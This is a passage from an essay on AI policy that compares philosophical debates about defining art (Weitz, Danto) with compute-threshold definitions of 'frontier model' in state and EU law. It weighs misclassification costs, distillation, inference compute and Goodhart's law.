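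Erler (2006) argues in *Dickie's Institutional Theory and the "Openness" of the Concept of Art* that the main flaws of Dickie's theory come from adopting part of Weitz's view that art is an open concept. Letting officials designate frontier models without stated criteria has a similar flaw, because nothing limits which models they may cover next.

### Two models that behave identically

Compute thresholds are missing from the table because they classify a model by how it was made. Suppose two models give the same answers to every question. One company trained the first from raw text with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. Another company distilled the second from a stronger teacher.

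*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds the teacher's work in generating the data to the student's own training. If the teacher uses a trillion parameters on each token and generates 10 trillion tokens, and the student has 200 billion parameters, the totals are:

Teacher: 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25

Student: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

Even including the teacher's work, the total is 3.2 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the state threshold. The distilled model is therefore not a frontier model in any of the three states, although no user could tell it apart from the one that is. Europe would presume that both pose systemic risk. New York's original Act would probably have covered both too, if training the teacher had taken more than 10^26 operations.

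Danto's argument about Warhol's boxes has the same structure, and *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (Danto, 1974) gives a more extreme example. Somebody puts paint in a centrifuge and lets it splat against a canvas, and by chance the result looks exactly like Rembrandt's *The Polish Rider*. Danto holds that the splat is neither deep nor searching and has no meaning, because of how it came about. Testers cannot tell the number of training operations from a model's answers, just as viewers cannot tell how the canvas was made by looking at it.

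The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a trained observer who looked long enough would always find a difference between two works. Danto replies that two indistinguishable works need only be logically possible. AI evaluators might well side with Goodman. Real models with such different histories probably differ somewhere, and further training might bring out a dangerous skill in one but not the other. That is a good reason to test both models thoroughly, but it doesn't show which is more dangerous. If their parameters were identical, even further training could not reveal a difference between them.

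It is reasonable to judge whether something is art by its history. People value a painting partly for what its maker meant or achieved, and an accidental splat of paint has no such history. The law sometimes has equally good reasons to consider origins. For example, it matters who issued a banknote, even though that is the only difference between a genuine note and a perfect counterfeit.

Risk is different. A criminal who wants help with a weapon gets the same help from both models. Training compute matters to a regulator as evidence of what a model can do, and it is useful evidence before anyone has tested the model. Once testers know the model's abilities, it should add little or nothing:

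P(harm | abilities, compute) ≈ P(harm | abilities)

The left side is the probability of harm given both the model's abilities and its training compute, and the right side is the probability given its abilities alone. The two are equal only if "abilities" includes everything the model is disposed to do, including any hidden behaviour its developer trained into it, and if the same people can use both models. On those assumptions, the two models are equally risky, and their training compute gives no reason to regulate only one of them.

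Compute is justified as a first filter because the law has to specify which models to examine before anyone knows their abilities. That reason no longer applies once tests have shown that the two models are the same, so it can't justify keeping them in different categories. California has a further reason to look at compute, because its legislature wanted to track frontier research and a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations indicates something about a developer's resources. This is a reason to ask the developer about its training runs, but it has little to do with how dangerous the finished model is.

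### Where the comparison breaks down

Danto describes a test of definitions that goes back to Socrates. People who have mastered a word can already tell which things it applies to, and a definition passes if it picks out all and only those things. A legal definition doesn't have to pass this test, because it stipulates a meaning instead of reporting one. If California replaced "frontier model" with "category A model" throughout its statute, nobody's duties would change. Schuett similarly says that in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the term "AI" was an "empty shell" and the annexes set the scope.

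Weitz thought that the great theories of art were recommendations presented as definitions. Clive Bell's theory of significant form is false as a description of all art, but it was good advice for critics of his day, who were preoccupied with literary and representational elements and needed to look at lines and colours again. Like a statute, advice can be useful or useless, but it isn't true or false.

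Purpose matters in defining art as well as in law, since Mag Uidhir and Magnus judge each concept of art by the inquiry it serves. A legislature, however, can decide by vote what a definition is for. If it leaves the purpose unstated, as Illinois did, critics first have to argue about which models the law should cover, much as philosophers argue about whether a bottle rack is art.

Legislatures can also amend a definition. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in her memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them three months later. Nobody can amend the word "art" this way, but what it covers still changes. When critics accepted post-impressionist painting, Danto writes, masks and weapons moved from anthropological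 museums to museums of fine art, and nothing had to move out. New York's amendment, by contrast, removed distilled models from the definition.

The greatest difference may be that a legal definition has to give people notice of what the law requires, while a definition of art does not. Schuett quotes a 1926 decision of the United States Supreme Court against any statute so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that definitions of art should preferably allow for borderline cases, because most classes outside mathematics have them. By that standard, a sharp line at 10^26 operations is a fault, since the difference between advanced and ordinary models is not sharp, but it is the best thing about the definition for a company that has to know whether it is breaking the law.

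Legal definitions change what people do, and definitions of art do too, to some extent. According to Danto, once an artist has made a new feature relevant, other artists take up the possibilities this opens. He also notes that if museums admitted only representational works to some prestigious exhibition, they would halve the number of available styles. But artists mostly want their work to count as art, while developers mostly have reason to keep their models outside a legal category that brings duties. Duchamp wanted people to argue about *Fountain*, whereas a company that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below a threshold of 10^26, would prefer that nobody noticed. A regulator therefore has to look for counterexamples, including some that exist only because developers were trying to avoid the definition.

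### What a counterexample can show

A counterexample can show that a legal definition does not fit the law's purpose in a particular case, but not that the definition is false. Lawmakers can then change the definition, change the purpose or accept the mismatch. Mag Uidhir and Magnus make a similar point about art, where a counterexample shows when not to use a concept.

Philosophers can use examples about Martians and centrifuges because a true definition of art has to hold in every possible case. A statute only has to work for models that somebody has built or is likely to build. A legislature can ignore the improbable case of two models with identical parameters and different histories, but two models that are about equally good at hacking could realistically fall on opposite sides of the threshold, because distillation is already common.

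Lawmakers could make a rule treat both models in any one such pair alike by moving the threshold. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 operations, for instance, would cover both models in the example above if it counted the teacher's work. But wherever the threshold is, developers may find one way to reach some ability with training compute above it and another way to reach the same ability with compute below it. The example therefore counts against every rule that relies on training compute alone, much as Danto's boxes count against every definition of art that relies on looks. Only a different kind of condition would help, such as a test of capability or New York's old distillation clause. A rule with this flaw may still make few enough mistakes to be worth having.

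### Whether Weitz supports open standards

An open standard states a general test and leaves officials or courts to apply it to each new model. For example, a law might cover any model that "could pose a severe risk to public safety" without setting a numerical threshold. Weitz's argument that artists would always produce cases no formula had anticipated seems to support this approach. AI developers also produce such cases. Distillation and large-scale reinforcement learning both raised questions that the 2023 threshold did not answer.

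But Weitz made an exception for concepts with boundaries drawn "for a special purpose", and a legal definition is clearly one of those. He thought closing the concept of art would rule out creativity. *Doing justice to traditional aesthetic theories* (2002) lists the common objection that a closed concept does not prevent artists from making something new. A compute threshold doesn't prevent anyone from building a new kind of model either, although it may not cover that model.

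*Weitz's Legacy* (2015) describes a common view of the later debate before challenging it. On that view, Weitz did not prove that art was indefinable, but he made later theorists account for art's openness. Lawmakers can likewise write definitions that allow for new kinds of model. For example, the European Union's condition that a model match or exceed the most advanced ones can apply to a model built in a way nobody has thought of yet.

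Weitz called a concept open if its conditions of application are "emendable and corrigible". By that test, a statutory definition is closed at any given time but open over the years, because the legislature can amend it. Fixed rules and open standards both require decisions about new cases, but they differ in who makes those decisions and in whether developers learn of them before or after they act. Critics could take as long as they liked to decide whether *Finnegans Wake* was a novel, because their answer had no legal consequences for James Joyce, but a large developer in New York risks a heavy penalty if it guesses wrongly about whether its model counts as a frontier model.

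Some lawyers reply that courts have always coped with vague terms. Schuett answers that some terms are much vaguer than others, and that judges would still have to build up a body of decisions as precise and understandable as a good statute. Schuett attributes the preference for definitions developed by courts partly to legal tradition, since common-law scholars are more used to them. The case for open standards therefore has to rest on the speed of technical change and the consequences of mistakes, with very little support from Weitz's argument about concepts.

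Weitz's warning against mistaking an account of the surviving Greek tragedies for a definition of tragedy is more useful to lawmakers. The figure of 10^26 operations began as a provisional trigger for a reporting rule. If a Claude model advanced the field in 2026 but took fewer operations to train, it would be the same mistake to conclude that the model was not really at the frontier.

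## When misclassified models make a threshold a bad rule

Critics of compute thresholds often point to a misclassified model and immediately conclude that legislators should use another definition. The full argument has four steps.

1. A legal definition should cover every model in its target class and no others.
2. Compute thresholds miss some models in the target class and cover some outside it.
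3. If a definition doesn't match its target class, legislators should replace it.
4. So legislators should replace compute thresholds.

Hardly anyone disputes that compute thresholds misclassify models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend them at length but still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Researchers disagree about what follows. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some think compute thresholds are desirable if regulators use them well. Others, such as the AI researcher Sara Hooker, would avoid them, and others still would use them only alongside measures closer to risk. They disagree about how closely a definition has to match the models it is meant to cover, and whether a replacement would do better.

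### A threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a threshold only to select models for a closer look, not to determine by itself which models need safety measures. When a model crosses the threshold, its developer would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The developer might also take a few precautions immediately, such as protecting the model from theft. The test results would then determine which further measures the law required, and the developer could drop any precaution that proved unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does a fuller assessment only if it does.

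In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose deciding how much risk is acceptable, working out which abilities would take a model past that limit, and using those abilities as the capability thresholds that models are tested against. American aviation regulators can state such a limit directly. The chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are far less reliable, so Koessler and colleagues would use them to inform the capability thresholds but not to determine them. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts compute as, "at best", a first filter.

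If a threshold is used only as a filter, its target class is larger: all the models worth examining. A model that took enormous compute to train but turned out to be harmless was still worth examining, so it isn't a counterexample to such a threshold.

This defence fits some laws better than others. President Biden's 2023 executive order used its threshold as a filter. It required companies to report their plans, security measures and test results, but did not order them to make a model safer. The European Union's threshold comes close to being a filter, because developers can rebut the presumption it creates, but those that don't must reduce their model's risks as well as assess them. Heim and Koessler suggest that the EU's codes of practice could require different safety measures depending on the test results.

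In California, New York and Illinois, the compute threshold decides whether the law covers a foundation model. A developer can't exempt a model above 10^26 operations by proving that it is harmless, and officials can't add a model below the threshold. The resulting duties mostly require developers to explain how they assess risks and to report what they find, so in that respect the threshold works more like an initial filter. But a large developer in Illinois still has to pay for an audit every year, even if all its models are harmless.

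When a threshold serves as a filter, later tests can correct over-inclusion but not under-inclusion. Suppose ten models are dangerous and only five of them exceed the threshold. Perfect tests would identify those five and clear every harmless model above the threshold, but nobody would test the other five dangerous models. Imperfect tests make under-inclusion worse, because if testers wrongly clear one of the five, the law applies its safety measures to only four. The European Commission can designate a model that the presumption misses, but that power is separate from the filter.

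Anyone who defends a threshold as a filter should therefore want a low one. Heim and Koessler partly agree. They cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and suggest that regulators could leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. A regulator worried about the capabilities of models trained with 10^26 operations would then start examining models at 10^25. If later improvements were equivalent to a 20-fold increase in compute, the filter would have to start at 5 × 10^24.

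### Every line is arbitrary somewhere

Another defence of thresholds is that no numerical line could satisfy the critics' first step. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI, point out in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, that there is something inherently arbitrary about a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66. Governments set speed limits anyway. American law also gives heightened scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes, even though a bank does not become dangerous at exactly that size.

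A legislature decides what "frontier model" means, and it has to put the line somewhere. That is a good answer to anyone who complains that a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is no more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26.

The comparison with speed limits is a poor answer to the more serious counterexamples. On the same road in the same car, driving at 66 miles per hour is slightly more dangerous than at 65, and driving at 100 is much more dangerous. Speed therefore ranks drivers roughly by danger, and the limit is an arbitrary point in that ranking. If the law regulated engine size instead, it would cover a large lorry that always keeps to the limit and miss a small sports car doing 120. Moving the line from 2.0 litres to 2.1 wouldn't satisfy critics of that law, because no number would cover the sports car and exclude the lorry.

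Training compute ranks models roughly by capability when they are built with the same methods, but it can rank them badly when the methods differ. DeepSeek-V3, for example, outscored Llama 3 405B on most benchmarks with far less compute. The fact that all thresholds are arbitrary doesn't justify a law that ranks Llama 3 405B above DeepSeek-V3.

Arnold and Bernardo expect any fixed number to become obsolete, possibly by being too low and too high at once, and call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". To stop an agency from stretching the law, they suggest a clause that limits future updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a particular risk. An update could therefore follow the frontier or respond to risk. They would also exempt a developer from some duties if, for example, its model has been in use for months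 without contributing to the risk in question.

### Rules and standards

A definition that matches the target class better might be worse in other ways, such as being less precise or less practicable, two qualities Schuett asks of a legal definition. Lawyers discuss this trade-off as a choice between rules, such as "Do not drive faster than 65 miles per hour," and standards, such as "Do not drive faster than is reasonable." A compute threshold is a rule, while a general test of danger to public safety is a standard.

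*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction but calls standards "principles". Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they quickly go out of date and can encourage superficial compliance. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who isn't sure which behaviour would help, but they cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as people learn more.

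That advice is about what developers must do, and it doesn't carry over easily to who counts as a frontier developer. It partly assumes that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. OpenAI and Anthropic probably can, and they have little doubt that a law on frontier AI covers them. Smaller companies are more likely to be unsure, and they are less able to pay lawyers to find out. It therefore makes some sense to combine a sharp rule about who is covered with broad principles about what they must do. California roughly does this, using a number to determine which developers are covered and then having the large ones write their own safety frameworks.

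The choice between a rule and a standard also depends on how many models might qualify. If there are only a dozen, officials can examine each one under a standard. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Officials would struggle to judge each of that many models carefully, but they could sort them with little effort using a rule.

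Compute thresholds give less certainty than their defenders sometimes suggest. Arnold and Bernardo admit that it isn't settled who should measure compute or how, but they think most developers will know which side of a threshold their models fall on, because training runs tend to differ by factors of ten. Some Claude models may be within a factor of ten of a threshold.

### Weighing misses against needless inclusions

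A count of counterexamples can be misleading because some errors are worse than others. Suppose there are 50 models, of which 10 belong to the target class, and two possible thresholds, a high one (Line A) and a low one (Line B).

| | Models covered | Rightly covered | Needlessly covered | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line A | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Line B | 30 | 9 | 21 | 1 |

Line A misclassifies 8 models and Line B misclassifies 22, so a critic who only counts errors will prefer A. Now let m be the cost to society of missing a model that belongs, and c the cost of covering one that doesn't. The total costs are:

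Line A: 5m + 3c

Line B: m + 21c

B is better when m + 21c is less than 5m + 3c, which simplifies to m > 4.5c. So if a miss is more than four and a half times as bad as a needless inclusion, B is the better rule even though it has almost three times as many counterexamples.

Both c and m depend on the duties. A disclosure duty might cost the developer of a harmless model $500,000 a year, while a licence that delays its release might cost $40 million. The benefit that the public loses when a model isn't covered, m, should also be larger for a licence, because a licence should prevent more harm than a report does. The next table uses invented figures in millions of dollars and includes two options that critics of thresholds rarely consider: covering no models (10m) and covering all 50 (40c).

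| Duty | m | c | No rule | Line A | Line B | All 50 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | 8 | 0.5 | 80 | 41.5 | **18.5** | 20 |
| Licensing, moderate benefit | 60 | 40 | 600 | **420** | 900 | 1,600 |
| Licensing, large benefit | 400 | 40 | 4,000 | 2,120 | **1,240** | 1,600 |

For light disclosure duties, the low line is much better than the high one, and covering every model would be almost as good. For licensing with a moderate benefit, the high line is best, and the low line is worse than having no rule. Line A misses half of the target class in every row, but whether that makes it a bad rule depends on what the law requires of the models it covers and on the alternatives.

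Heavier duties don't always call for a higher threshold, as the last row shows. Heim and Koessler say that, all else being equal, stricter requirements should go with a higher threshold. That holds if a stricter duty increases the harm from a needless inclusion by a larger factor than the harm from a miss. But if licensing would prevent a great deal of harm, the harm from a miss can grow by just as large a factor, and the low threshold is again better.

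Writers on international agreements mostly follow Heim and Koessler's pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements, three of which set one compute threshold for licensing or monitoring and a higher one for prohibition. Two would regulate training above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^27. The third would regulate it above 10^22 and prohibit it above 10^24. All three set the prohibition threshold 100 times higher than the regulation threshold, though the third proposal's thresholds are 1,000 times lower than those of the other two.

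Existing laws don't follow the pattern. The European Union requires developers to reduce systemic risks and has the lower threshold, while the American states rely more on disclosure and have the higher one. Europe's choice is easier to defend than it looks, because rebuttal shortens the time a harmless model has to bear the duties, which reduces c. The states' choice is harder to defend by this reasoning, because light duties make a low threshold easier to justify.

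Nobody knows m, but we can calculate how much a developer's compliance would have to reduce risk for Line B to be better. California counts damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic. If a needless inclusion costs $500,000, Line B is better as long as covering one more dangerous model is worth at least $2.25 million. Coverage would be worth that much if it cut the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by about 0.23 percentage points. If a needless inclusion costs $40 million, coverage would have to be worth at least $180 million, so it would have to cut that chance by 18 percentage points. People who disagree about Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 may agree on which models it covers but have very different estimates of these figures.

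The same sums can test a capability standard as a replacement. Suppose officials using one misjudged one model in five. They would miss 2 of the 10 target models and needlessly cover 8 of the other 40, for a total of 2m + 8c. The standard would beat Line A if m is more than about 1.7c and Line B if m is less than 13c. Between those values it would beat both, provided that the burden of testing all 50 models and leaving their developers unsure of the result is no greater than the difference in totals.

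### Goodhart's law

Critics can reply that a threshold changes what developers do, and so changes its own errors, which these sums treat as fixed. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it used to track once people have a reason to control it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan invoked the law in December 2026 to argue against a limit on pretraining loss, according to IT之家.

Compute is harder to manipulate than loss. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a less capable model. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a company that planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26 can stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and lose very little, but the model that escapes the law was near the threshold anyway. A company that planned 5 × 10^26 would have to give up four-fifths of its compute.

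The greater danger is that developers replace compute that the law counts with something it doesn't count. Ansari cites four techniques for building a frontier model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers. The counting rules determine how well the first three work, and a regulator could close some of the gaps by counting the compute used to train any model a developer reuses in whole or in part. The fourth is harder to address because it happens after training.

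Training compute seems to have become a less reliable proxy for capability mainly because methods improved, so Anthropic's models below 10^26 operations are probably not an example of Goodhart's law. Training with less compute saves a company money whether or not a law counts the operations, and Anthropic has asked for a threshold that would cover more of its own models. Heim and Koessler describe improvements in methods as natural progress rather than circumvention. That is fair to developers, but a regulator misses the model in either case.

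Goodhart's law also applies to capability tests, which weakens it as an argument for replacing compute thresholds with them. As Heim and Koessler note, developers can deliberately lower a benchmark score too. The cost of using independent testers to prevent this should be included in the calculations above.

### A filter that misses the leading models

The critics' best reply is that even if a threshold is only a filter, 10^26 is a bad one. A filter for frontier models should at least catch the models that lead the field, but some of the Claude models that pushed the frontier in 2026 were below that threshold. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, who want audits of frontier developers, used pretraining compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

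The worked example understated this problem by giving every miss the same cost. Suppose one of the five models that Line A misses is the most capable, and missing it costs 10m. Line A then costs 14m + 3c, while Line B, which catches that model, still costs m + 21c. Line B is better when m is more than about 1.4c. In the table's case of licensing with a moderate benefit, Line A's cost rises from $420 million to $960 million, so Line B, at $900 million, becomes the better choice.

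*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute used when a model answers (inference compute) "threatens to break this entire approach", because it could make a model below any training threshold as powerful as those above it. But the paper also says that a model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. Arnold and Bernardo add that, with the same inference compute, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. Training compute therefore keeps some value as a filter, as Ansari also concludes, though it can't show how much inference compute a particular user will apply.

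The objection about leading models is stronger against 10^26 than against compute thresholds in general. A threshold of 10^25 would catch more of the Claude models, and lighter duties would limit the burden of covering extra models. But lowering the threshold would only help temporarily. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10^25 today is already more permissive than 10^26 was in October 2023.
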